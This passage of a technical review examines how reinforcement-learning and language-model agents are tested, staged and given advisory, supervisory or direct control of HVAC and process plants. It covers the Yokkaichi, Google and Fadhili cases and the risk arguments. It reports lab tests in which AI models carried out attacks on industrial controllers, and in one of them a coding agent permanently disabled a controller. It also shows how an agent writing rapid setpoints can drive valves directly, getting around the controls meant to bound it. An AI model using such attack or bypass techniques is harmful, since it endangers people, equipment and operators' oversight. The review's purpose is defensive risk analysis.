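where $c$ is the cost of a simulated run. If $\kappa$ is near zero, better knowledge would hardly lower the cost, and the owner can keep MPC. If it is large, a second test checks whether the model's errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn or are only noise. On their benchmark problems, the screening was up to 21 times faster than training an agent to find out.

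### From a digital twin to an occupied house

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control had tested it in a real building. Simulation can overstate or understate how well an agent will perform. In one study the paper describes, an agent used 29% more energy in simulation than an ideal model predictive controller. In the real building, it held temperatures 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

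A trial in Madrid shows what a digital twin can miss. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained an agent only in a digital twin of a house, then let it run the heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, the agent chose the heat pump's water temperature and which floor-heating valves to open. Room temperatures mostly stayed within the range the residents had chosen, and the few deviations in the bathroom area were less than 1 °C.

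The twin had been wrong in many ordinary ways:

- It included two measurements that the house's sensors could not provide, so the team had to retrain the agent without them.
- Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed substantially from the weather file used in training.
- Residents took showers and left the bathroom door open, which spread moisture in a way the twin did not reproduce.
- Sunshine through the large windows often warmed rooms to their upper limit or beyond, even with the heating valves shut.
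- The valve relays sat in a metal cabinet that weakened the Wi-Fi signal. If a relay lost its connection, a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision.
- Residents who felt no immediate change kept adjusting the thermostat, because a heated floor responds slowly.

Manjavacas and colleagues corrected the weather data and the moisture model after comparing them with the house, and control improved. The agent learned only in the twin, but the team kept using the house to correct the twin. The trial is good evidence that such an agent can run a house in mild weather, but it is not direct evidence of savings, because the team compared the agent with ordinary controllers only in simulation.

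A mismatch between the simulator and the real machine matters more when the machine is fast. A one-minute delay hardly affects a heated floor, but a much shorter one can make a hydraulic arm miss its target. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) reports a test in which researchers moved trained policies to a second simulator that included delays missing from the first. The policies' success rate at high precision dropped noticeably, while a controller that planned its movements as it went kept its precision.

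### Releasing an agent in stages

Owners can find many of these faults at little risk by connecting the agent to the plant gradually. For example, an agent might eventually choose a chilled-water setpoint anywhere between 40 and 52 °F.

Engineers start by testing the agent in a simple simulation, which exposes programming mistakes and badly chosen rewards. If the agent also trained in that simulator, the test reveals little about the simulator's own errors, so a second simulator makes a better test. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to tune the controllers of a laboratory machine that winds thin film. A proposed change could be applied only if simulation showed that it respected the machine's limits, improved on the current tuning, and stayed stable when the simulator's parameters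 shifted.

Next, engineers connect the plant's real controllers to a simulated process. The controllers send their usual electrical signals or messages, and a computer returns the temperatures that the simulated chiller would produce. This tests the wiring, units, delays and timeouts. Mulayim and colleagues lost about seven days of their month to five failures of outside software connections or measuring equipment. This stage can uncover problems of that kind. Engineers can also unplug a cable during the test to check whether the old controller takes over.

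In the third stage, the agent runs in parallel with the old controller. It receives live readings and produces setpoints, which the software logs but does not apply. Engineers learn whether live data resembles the training data and how often the agent proposes something absurd, but not how the plant would have responded. If the agent proposes 48 °F while the old controller holds 44 °F, the next reading reflects 44 °F, so the agent is never tested on the conditions its own setpoints would create.

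The owner then lets the agent act within narrow limits, perhaps 43 to 45 °F. For the first time, engineers can compare the agent's predictions with the results of its actions, and compare energy use under the agent with energy use under the old controller. They also gain records of settings that nobody had tried.

If predictions and measurements agree, the owner widens the limits, perhaps to 42–48 °F, and repeats the comparison. Good results at 45 °F are weak evidence about 50 °F, where the coils may no longer dry the air enough. Each wider range therefore needs its own trial, preferably in both hot and mild weather.

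### How little a clean trial proves

Suppose the agent runs the plant for 35 days, makes a decision every five minutes, and never fails. It has made $35 \times 288 = 10{,}080$ decisions. If each has the same independent chance $p$ of failure, the chance of a clean trial is $(1-p)^{10{,}080}$. The highest $p$ that would still produce a clean trial 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}080}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}080} \approx 0.0003$$

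A year contains 105,120 such decisions, so the owner cannot rule out up to about 31 failures a year, or one every 12 days. By the same reasoning, Zhan and colleagues' 2,000 hours without a violation are compatible with up to about 13 violations a year. An owner would need about three years without a failure to lower the bound to one a year.

Neighboring decisions are not independent, because they share the same weather, sensors and equipment. A stuck sensor can spoil all 288 decisions in a day. Counting days is therefore safer, and 35 clean days put the upper bound at about 8% of days, or up to 30 bad days a year. That is nearly the same number of incidents as counting decisions gives, but each could contain hundreds of wrong decisions instead of one.

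Conditions that change slowly, such as the season, weaken the evidence further. Thirty-five days in spring include no heat wave, however many decisions the agent makes, so the trial can't reveal a failure that occurs only when every chiller is near capacity.

The calculation uses only data from the trial. Good results from the earlier stages, or a strong physical reason why a failure cannot occur, may justify more confidence. Without either, a month without failures mainly shows that the agent does not fail constantly.

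### Drift and the cost of retraining

Even a well-tested model loses accuracy as the plant changes, a process called drift. In a building, mineral scale builds up inside a chiller's condenser tubes, a pump wears, or a tenant turns offices into a clinic. In a chemical plant, a catalyst slowly loses its activity. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes the same problem in particle accelerators, where temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling change the machine while the simulator stays the same. Drift is easy to overlook in a cooled building because the regulatory controllers still hold every setpoint the agent chooses, even though those setpoints are no longer good ones.

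A frozen model gets steadily less accurate, but retraining it produces new weights that the old trial did not test. An owner who retrains every month replaces each version before a 35-day trial can finish. Yearly retraining leaves time for a full trial, but each version must then run for most of a year while its training data ages.

Letting the agent learn continuously avoids the wait but removes the chance to check each version. In the Indiana house, one learned parameter represented the area through which sunshine warms the building. During the month it drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the agent did not have enough varied data, and that the heating often ran at a different power from the one it had planned. The agent can also learn from an event that did not happen, if a message is lost and the software records a setpoint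 change that the thermostat never received. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back before using the data.

A language-model agent becomes outdated when its descriptions of the plant are out of date. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) lists dependence on precise digital representations among the limits of such systems. If a technician replaces a pump and nobody updates the equipment list, the agent will plan for the old pump.

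Owners can reduce the work of reapproval by changing less of the controller or retraining it less often. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learning agent adjusts only the parameters of an MPC model as a catalyst ages. Engineers can approve a physically sensible range for each parameter in advance, and a rule that the sunlit area may not fall below zero would have caught the error in Indiana. Owners can also retrain only when predictions and measurements start to diverge, instead of on fixed dates. That comparison covers only the plant's current operating conditions, so in winter it can miss that a model has become inaccurate for summer.

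## Advisory, supervisory and direct control

After an agent passes its tests, the owner has to decide how its output will reach the equipment. The agent can have an advisory role, a supervisory role or direct control, depending on who or what stands between its output and the actuator.

In an advisory role, the agent recommends chilled water at 46 °F, and nothing changes until an operator enters that temperature in the control system. In a supervisory role, the agent enters the temperature itself, and regulatory controllers move valves and motors until the water reaches it. In direct control, the agent's output is the valve position, say 38% open, with no regulatory controller in between. Other software may still check or reject this value, but if the water gets too warm a minute later, the valve will not open further until the agent changes its output.

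One agent can have several roles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a chiller agent from Luo and colleagues that chose setpoints and also whether equipment was on or off. If an agent sets a water temperature, a regulatory controller can hold it, but if the agent orders a third pump to run, the controller has little left to do. An owner should therefore classify each value that an agent can write, not the agent as a whole.

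### Published scales of automation

Researchers usually rank automation by how much it leaves to people. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person.

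In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system can be highly automated in some functions and hardly at all in others. They rated four separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An advisory chiller agent does most of the first three and none of the fourth. It can still have a lot of influence, because it selects the readings and discards most of the options before a person sees anything.

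Neither scale separates an agent that sets a target temperature from one that sets a valve position, so both could be at level 7. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, did separate them when it announced a field test. It sorted its AI products by whether the software proposes a target to operators, enters the target itself, or enters the manipulated variable (the quantity a controller adjusts, such as a valve opening).

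| Role | Between the output and the actuator | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Yokogawa's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A person | 2 to 5 | Operational support for people |
| Supervisory | A regulatory controller | 6 to 10 | Support for areas with automation built in |
| Direct control | At most a check on the command | 6 to 10 | Autonomous control |

Level 5 counts as advisory here because nothing happens until a person acts, even if the person only clicks a button.

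### The first process computers

Early process computers went through the same roles within a few years. In the late 1950s, some served as operator guides, which read the instruments, calculated better settings and printed them for operators to set by hand. In 1959 Texaco let a computer at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, adjust the setpoints of the existing analog controllers. In 1962 the British company ICI replaced the analog controllers at a soda-ash works in Fleetwood, England, with a Ferranti Argus computer. The computer operated 129 valves itself, an arrangement engineers called direct digital control.

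Computers of that period broke down often, so the choice of role mattered. If a computer failed while adjusting setpoints, the analog controllers kept holding the last setpoints. If it failed while driving valves, every loop it ran lost its controller at once, so plants kept backup equipment for critical loops. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers divided the work among many small computers that each ran a few loops, an arrangement called a distributed control system (DCS). Yokogawa introduced its version, CENTUM, in 1975.

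Software has moved valves directly for more than sixty years. In recent cases, the rule for moving them has come from training rather than from an equation written by an engineer.

### Google's data centers, 2016 to 2018

Google and DeepMind started with an advisory system. From 2016, it recommended ways to save energy in cooling Google's data centers, and operators vetted and carried out the recommendations. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

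The version announced in August 2018 carried out its own decisions. Every five minutes, it sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud. Like the later chiller agent of Luo and colleagues, the software compared many combinations of actions and sent back the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety limits. A person approving every decision would have had to review 288 a day.

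Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- **Uncertainty estimation:** the software discards actions whose results it cannot predict with confidence.
- **Two-layer verification:** the software checks its chosen actions against limits that operators have defined, and the local control system then checks them against its own.
- **Continuous monitoring:** software watches for violations of the safety limits.
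- **Automatic failover:** after a violation, the system goes to a neutral state.
- **Smooth transfer:** the changeover avoids sudden changes to the equipment.
- **Constant communication:** the cloud software and the site stay in contact.
- **Backup rules:** the site's conventional rules take over when AI control ends.
- **Human override:** operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence.

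Uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification can stop a bad action before it reaches the equipment. Most of the other mechanisms detect problems and return the site to ordinary control. Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range later.

At launch, each ton of cooling took 12% less energy than the historical baseline, and nine months later it took about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples over the period. The evidence is weaker than in the chiller trials of Luo and colleagues, where the old controller ran on alternate days, because a comparison with the past can also reflect changes in weather, equipment or load. One operator was impressed that the system had learned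 to save energy in winter by making colder water than usual, a saving that depends on the season. The percentages apply only to cooling, which is a fraction of a data center's total energy use.

Gamble and Gao call this "direct" control, meaning that no person carries out the actions. The system was probably supervisory by the definition used here, because the local control system implemented the actions and the example of colder water suggests that the software wrote temperature setpoints.

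It is also uncertain whether Google used reinforcement learning, though the system was a learning agent either way. Rawat will not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. This caution is reasonable because such software is also close to model predictive control.

### A brewery where advice was enough

The work that Google's operators complained about depends on how often a plant needs a decision. At Craft Bank, a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, a single recommendation covered a whole batch. Yokogawa worked out a temperature schedule in a simulation of the fermentation, using FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The brewmaster reviewed the schedule and set the temperatures by hand. Fermentation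 took 240 hours instead of 336 and the beer met all its quality criteria, according to Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*. The brewery had so few settings to enter that it had little to gain by automating that step.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

Another user of FKDPP, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, needed a decision roughly every 15 minutes. A distillation column there separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators adjusted two valves by hand, day and night, to keep the liquid level steady while heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Engineers had tried to automate the job with PID and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to provide setpoints for PID loops. Neither worked, partly because rain or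 snow changed the air temperature suddenly.

JSR owned the plant when the project began in August 2020, and the business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. The team first built a simulator of the plant. FKDPP needed about 30 learning trials there to produce a usable policy, Yokogawa's Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers then checked the policy against past and live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, the agent only advised operators, who reviewed its valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

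The agent then operated the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The team had aimed for at least 30 days, and the run ended because the plant was due for maintenance. No operator took over, and all the product met its specification. But the operators were nervous, and in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

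ENEOS formally adopted the agent in March 2023, after almost a year of operation in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the agent used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than operators had, a figure that does not cover the plant's total steam use. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS said at a Yokogawa conference that by 2026 the agent had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

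All these figures come from the vendor and its customer. The two managers who set up the project, one from each company, had served together on the committee that wrote the Japanese government's guidelines for evaluating such AI. The steam figure compares the agent with manual control, so it doesn't show how the agent would perform against a good automatic controller, if anyone could build one for this column.

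The years of service are more persuasive than the 35 days. By the calculation in the previous section, four years without a failure would lower the upper bound from about 8% of days to about 0.2%, or less than one bad day a year. But this holds only if the model stayed the same, because the count of days without failure restarts with each new version. Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model changed. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after a maintenance shutdown, while its later case study describes a new, more stable version that started after the shutdown in early 2022. Plant staff were also building another version.

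### What the Yokkaichi agent writes to

Yokogawa also uses the word "direct", but in a stronger sense than Google. It based its claim to a world first on AI that changes the manipulated variable. *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー* (Kobuchi, 2025), a set of slides published by Japan's economy ministry, describes an agent that adjusts two valves supplying waste heat to the reboiler, the heater that boils the liquid from the column, while PID and APC continue to run other parts of the column. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), however, credits the agent with "setpoint adjustments". The accounts that mention valves are more detailed and include the plant staff's own, so the agent probably did control the valves directly.

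Donepudi and colleagues also report that Yokogawa installs such agents on a separate computer at about Level 2.5 or 3 of the Purdue model, where they exchange data with the DCS through OPC, a common standard for industrial software. At Yokkaichi, the agent works within rule-based limits, and the DCS keeps its alarms and its interlocks, which block an operation unless set conditions are met. Operators can stop the agent and return to normal operation. However, no regulatory controller corrects the two valves. An agent can therefore be fairly high in the Purdue model and still have direct control.

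The agent went straight from an advisory role to direct control because these valves had no working regulatory controller for it to supervise. ENEOS chose the column for that reason. Sakura said the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well. Such gaps may be common. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa guessed, without survey figures, that many customers would say 50% to 70% of their control points run without manual intervention. At the remaining points, an agent with direct control would replace a person's adjustments and leave the existing control loops unchanged.

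Yokkaichi reverses the arrangement in the chiller trials, because its agent learned in a simulator but moves valves.

### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents were working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control acid gas removal, in which an amine solvent absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas. Steam then heats the solvent to drive off those gases so the plant can reuse it. Circulating too much solvent wastes steam and pumping power, while too little leaves acid gas in the product.

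Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. The vendor reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and around 5% in power use, along with a significant decrease in manual intervention. The announcement gives no baseline or trial length, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. In April 2026, Control Global repeated the figures and still described the evaluation as unfinished.

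The announcement states that the agents "directly and autonomously control" the process but does not specify whether they write valve positions or setpoints. At Yokkaichi, similar wording referred to valves. But a modern gas plant normally has working flow and temperature loops, so setpoints would be the more natural choice at Fadhili. An owner who wanted to copy the project would need to know which, because if the agents wrote setpoints and then stopped, the existing loops would keep holding the last targets.

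### Cases near the boundaries

A simple test of whether an agent is advisory is whether the plant keeps its old setpoint when the operator leaves the room. A chiller agent whose recommendation becomes the new setpoint after ten minutes unless the operator objects is supervisory, at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, because the setpoint changes even if the operator is absent. An agent whose operator accepts every recommendation without reading it is still advisory by this test, although the protection may be slight.

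Advice can also become a decision when nobody checks part of it. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes software from Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC that grades photographs of pipes A, B or C for corrosion, where C means no problem. The council notes that its rating of how far people can avert an error would change if engineers stopped confirming the C grades. A C grade would then in effect be a decision that nobody needs to check the pipe.

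A setpoint that changes every few seconds tests the boundary between supervisory and direct control. Suppose a loop approaches each new setpoint exponentially, with time constant $\tau$. After a time $T$ it has covered the fraction

$$1-e^{-T/\tau}$$

of the distance. If $\tau$ is 60 seconds, the loop covers over 99% of the distance in five minutes but only 8% in five seconds. An agent that writes a setpoint every five minutes leaves the regulatory controller time to do its job. One that writes every five seconds can use the controller as a remote control for the valve. For a cooling valve with only the proportional term, the opening is $u = K_p(y-r)$, where $y$ is the measured temperature and $r$ the setpoint. To get an opening $u^*$, the agent writes

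$$r = y - \frac{u^*}{K_p}$$

If the air is at 14.5 °C and each degree of error opens the valve by 20%, an agent can open the valve to 60% by choosing a setpoint of 11.5 °C. The integral term complicates the calculation, but the agent can compensate for it if it has the controller's tuning parameters. Such an agent directly controls the valve in practice, even if a diagram shows it as supervisory. An owner can prevent this by limiting how often and how far the agent may change the setpoint.

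Some agents are much faster. Yokogawa (2023) offers FKDPP on a small on-site controller with control cycles as short as 0.01 seconds. Nobody can approve 100 commands a second, so an advisory role is impossible at that speed.

An agent that writes controller code is harder to classify. It is advisory if an engineer reviews the code and loads it into the controller. If the agent can load the code itself, it can change the regulatory controller that the supervisory role depends on, and the new code will keep moving valves after the agent has stopped. Errors in code can also stay hidden longer than a bad setpoint, which usually shows up in the next readings. For example, a bad instruction for restarting a chiller after a power cut may do nothing until the next power cut, perhaps a year later. Such an agent is better treated as control-adjacent automation, which is software that doesn't move actuators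 itself but changes what controllers or operators rely on. The owner should test its code as thoroughly as any other change to the controller.

### Language-model agents in 2026

Language models in industrial plants were still mainly advisory in 2026. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a solutions architect at Yokogawa, told Control Global in April that users could add generative AI to their systems to get recommendations, "though not yet for closed-loop control". His caution is notable because Yokogawa already sells direct control by reinforcement learning. He described customers who use language models to search and summarize their data. The review by Neubauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in buildings, where few studies reached a live pilot.

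Other vendors are preparing for agents that act. In BizTech's *AI Agents on the Factory Floor* (2026), Russ Ford of Honeywell suggests starting agents on predictable work such as sensor malfunctions, routine startups and shutdowns, shift handovers and logbook updates. Ford would keep people involved in emergencies, safety-critical decisions and changes to the operating limits, and confine every operational action to fixed rules. Ford also warns of "agentwashing", where sellers relabel ordinary analytics or advisory software as agents. These are proposals from an executive whose company sells automation, and the article names no plant where a language-model agent runs equipment.

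Ford gives updating the logbook as an example of a low-risk task that an agent could do without approval, while a change to a critical process could need explicit authorization. But the next shift may use a logbook entry to decide which pump is safe to start, so the agent can affect the process without controlling it directly. A wrong entry can damage equipment if an operator relies on it.

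## Why acting close to the physical process is considered riskier

Most owners who let a learning agent run equipment still keep it away from the valves. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Physical effects are often irreversible.
2. Near the actuator, fewer independent checks stand between an error and its effect.
3. The process can leave its safe range faster than people can respond.
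4. Nobody can verify how a learned model will behave in every rare state of the plant.
5. Any path by which an agent can write to the plant is also a path for an attacker.

Each premise is true of some processes and false or beside the point for others.

### Damage that nobody can undo

The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC defines safety in OT as physical safety, because these systems control equipment that can harm people. A mistake can cause injuries that restoring a backup cannot undo, and it can also destroy equipment.

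In September 2026, the security company Forescout published a laboratory experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked as a coding agent. Researchers asked it to adapt a known attack on one industrial controller to a similar controller, and it succeeded with a lot of expert help. They then asked it to extend the attack, and one of the programs it tried permanently disabled the controller. The agent had been following its instructions. Forescout concluded that an authorized agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack one.

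The experiment is weak evidence about ordinary control, because breaking into a controller's software is much more invasive than sending it a new setpoint. The damage was also partly due to the controller's design. Forescout notes that debugging access would probably have made the failed programs easier to diagnose, and that stronger separation inside the device could have limited the harm.

How reversible an error is depends largely on what the process serves. Attackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems, spoiling food and starting fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Refrigeration is a slow process, and staff can bring the temperature back down, but the spoiled food is lost. An afternoon of excess warmth could ruin a clinic's stock of medicines, whereas an office would recover completely by evening.

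A manufacturer can also lose a batch of goods without any damage to its machines. *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes a manufacturer that can no longer trust its temperature and pressure records after an intrusion. It cannot show how it made the parts in its warehouse, so customers may refuse them.

The premise therefore holds for many physical processes, but not all. An owner can test whether it holds for their own process by asking how operators would undo the worst command the agent is permitted to send, how long that would take and what it would cost.

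### What stands between an error and its effect

Plants with serious hazards rely on several layers of protection. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), credits the combination of a basic safety alarm and a correct operator response with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, the risk reduction factor an owner claims for the ordinary control system must be less than 10, according to slides from HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016).

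Suppose an agent makes one dangerous error a year. The ordinary controls stop about nine errors in ten, operators responding to alarms stop nine in ten of the rest, and the safety instrumented system fails once in 100 demands. Accidents then occur at a rate of

$$1 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\ \text{per year}$$

If the agent bypasses the ordinary controls, the rate rises to one in 1,000 years.

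Keeping a regulatory controller between the agent and the valve provides less protection than this argument implies, because the controller works toward whatever setpoint it receives. If an agent sets the chilled water to 60 °F on a hot day, the controller will deliver it at that temperature. The protection comes from limiting the setpoints that the control system will accept, and an engineer can limit valve commands as well.

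The controller also corrects for disturbances between the agent's decisions, and keeps doing so if the agent stops. It makes good limits easier to write, too. A water temperature range of 40 to 52 °F is reasonable in any weather, while a valve position range of 20% to 60% might suit April but leave the building short of cooling in July.

The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the agent, the regulatory controller and the alarm all read the same stuck sensor, only the safety instrumented system is left, and the accident rate in the example rises to one in 100 years. The Health and Safety Laboratory's slides use a definition of the basic control system that includes operators' actions, and by that definition an operator who routinely types in an agent's recommendations is part of the control system rather than a separate layer that checks it.

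An agent that acts close to the physical process can therefore have more layers of protection around it than one that acts further away. The agent at Yokkaichi moves valves, but the plant kept its alarms and interlocks. An agent that can write any setpoint in a building with one temperature sensor may face fewer checks.

### Twenty minutes or twenty seconds

How long a process takes to reach its limit depends on the remaining margin and the rate of change:

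$$t = \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{rate}}$$

Suppose an agent leaves a tank's inlet valve too far open. The tank has 10 cubic metres of free volume and fills at a net 0.5 cubic metres per minute:

$$t = \frac{10}{0.5} = 20\ \text{minutes}$$

In a second plant, a similar error raises the pressure in a vessel. The pressure is 2 bar below the limit and rising by 0.1 bar per second:

$$t = \frac{2}{0.1} = 20\ \text{seconds}$$

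PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes the usual order of events in a refinery. The process first crosses an alarm setting, then a trip setting at which the safety instrumented system acts, and finally reaches an unsafe state. Engineers call the whole interval the process safety time. People do not get all of it, because the part after the trip is left for the safety equipment to work.

Suppose the tank's alarm sounds when 8 cubic metres of space remain and the trip acts when 1 cubic metre remains. The alarm sounds after four minutes, the operator then has 14 minutes to respond, and the shut-off valve has two minutes to close. If the vessel's alarm and trip are set in the same proportions, its alarm sounds after four seconds, the operator has 14 seconds to respond, and the safety equipment has two seconds to act.

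An operator with fourteen minutes has time to read the alarm, look at the level and close a valve, or call a colleague who can, but fourteen seconds may not be enough to find the right screen. Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, lists the time available among the things to consider before counting a person as a protection layer. It adds that people responding to an alarm are almost always busy with other tasks, and that nobody can predict what the rest of the process will be doing then. Two seconds is also very short for a large valve, so an engineer would probably move the vessel's trip further from the limit, add a relief valve, or both.

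The rate may not stay constant. In a reaction that heats itself, the pressure can rise faster and faster. If the vessel's rate starts at 0.1 bar per second and doubles every five seconds, the pressure after $t$ seconds has risen by

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{\ln 2}\left(2^{t/5}-1\right)$$

and it reaches the limit in less than 10 seconds instead of 20.

An agent that decides every five minutes, like Luo and colleagues' chiller agent, would make about four more decisions before the tank overflowed, so it could correct its own mistake. In the vessel it would make none, while a conventional controller that recalculates ten times a second would make 200.

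The premise is plainly true of the vessel, where it rules out relying on people or a slow agent to catch the error. It supports having separate, automatic equipment that can stop the process in time, but that equipment has to act directly on an actuator.

### States that no test has covered

The chiller agent of Luo and colleagues worked from 50 measurements. If testers sorted each into only three bands, low, normal and high, there would be

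$$3^{50} \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

combinations. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 23 billion years.

Most of those combinations will never occur, so testers can be selective. A simulator could test all 5,001 states with at most two abnormal measurements overnight. Allowing three adds 156,800 more. However, serious incidents often involve several things going wrong together, such as a heat wave, a failed pump and a newly replaced sensor. The simulator may also be inaccurate for such states, because engineers have little data from them.

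Gathering evidence from plant operation is no quicker. Under IEC 61511, an owner may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). To demonstrate even that modest rate with 95% confidence from operation alone, an owner would need to run the same version of the model for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure.

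Conventional controllers have not passed such a test either, because nobody has tried a building's sequence of operations in every combination of weather, load and broken equipment. But engineers can work out a written rule's output in advance, even for temperatures the plant has never reached. They have no such assurance about a neural network's output. Researchers can prove limits on the output of some small networks, but such a proof does not establish how the plant will respond.

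Official guidance also warns that AI can lack the explainability people need to diagnose its errors, and that it may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions on its own, according to *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*. In one distillation benchmark, a trained agent handled disturbances badly, which gives these concerns some experimental support.

This premise holds for nearly every learning agent, largely regardless of how directly it controls the process. A model that advises an operator is no better verified than one that moves a valve, but the owner can change how much harm an untested output can do. A fixed limit outside the model applies in every state, including those nobody thought to test.

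### A way in for attackers

An agent that writes to a plant's control systems needs a network connection, an account and permission to make changes. An attacker who takes over the agent, or the computer it runs on, gets all three.

Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, published laboratory tests on 6 October 2026 that show how useful such a connection could be. Its isolated test site in Virginia imitated a factory, with real controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. AI models achieved all eight attack objectives the firm gave them. In one run, a model went from breaching the edge of the network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In another test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά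 συστήματα* (2026) reports that people approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect.

A single computer running the site's supervisory software already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified, so anyone who controlled that computer could command all 14. Giving a learning agent broad permission to change setpoints would add another computer from which an intruder could command many devices.

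Defenses worked some of the time, but the models often found a way around them. Firewalls and separated networks slowed the models or blocked particular actions. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely.

Booz Allen called its results preliminary. The effects in a real plant would depend on the plant's design, its mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access. Eurasia Review notes that the company chose the objectives and the setting and did not name the models, and that independent replication is needed to establish how widely the results apply. The tests also targeted conventional industrial equipment, so they are good evidence that dangerous write paths already exist, but they do not measure how much risk an agent adds.

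Attackers can disrupt industrial sites without using AI or hijacking an AI agent. In the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. Forescout's experiment suggests that the more technical attacks still take a lot of work. Even with a specialist helping, the last stage of its first attack took eight and a half hours and about $536 in model use for one controller. The security company Frenos found that three leading commercial models produced workable attack plans in about 90% of attempts, but the models were given information about the target, and their plans sometimes relied on access they did not have.

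The premise is true almost by definition, and it applies to setpoints as well as valves. How much it matters depends on what the agent's account can change. If the controller accepts only one setpoint from the agent, between 40 and 52 °F, an attacker who steals the account can make a building uncomfortable. An account that can reprogram controllers is far more dangerous, even if it never sends a command to a valve.

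### Control-adjacent automation

Control-adjacent automation does not move actuators itself, but it can change the setpoints, alarms, displays, control code and logbooks that controllers and operators rely on to move them. It therefore carries part of the risk of direct control.

A wrong setpoint is the simplest case. If an agent raises the tank's target level above the safe maximum, the regulatory controller will open the inlet valve and keep filling. The result is much the same as if the agent had opened the valve itself.

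Alarms are less obvious. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for operating chemical processes with language-model agents, uses a common design. For a measurement $PV$, a high alarm turns on when

$$PV \ge L$$

and clears only when

$$PV < L - h$$

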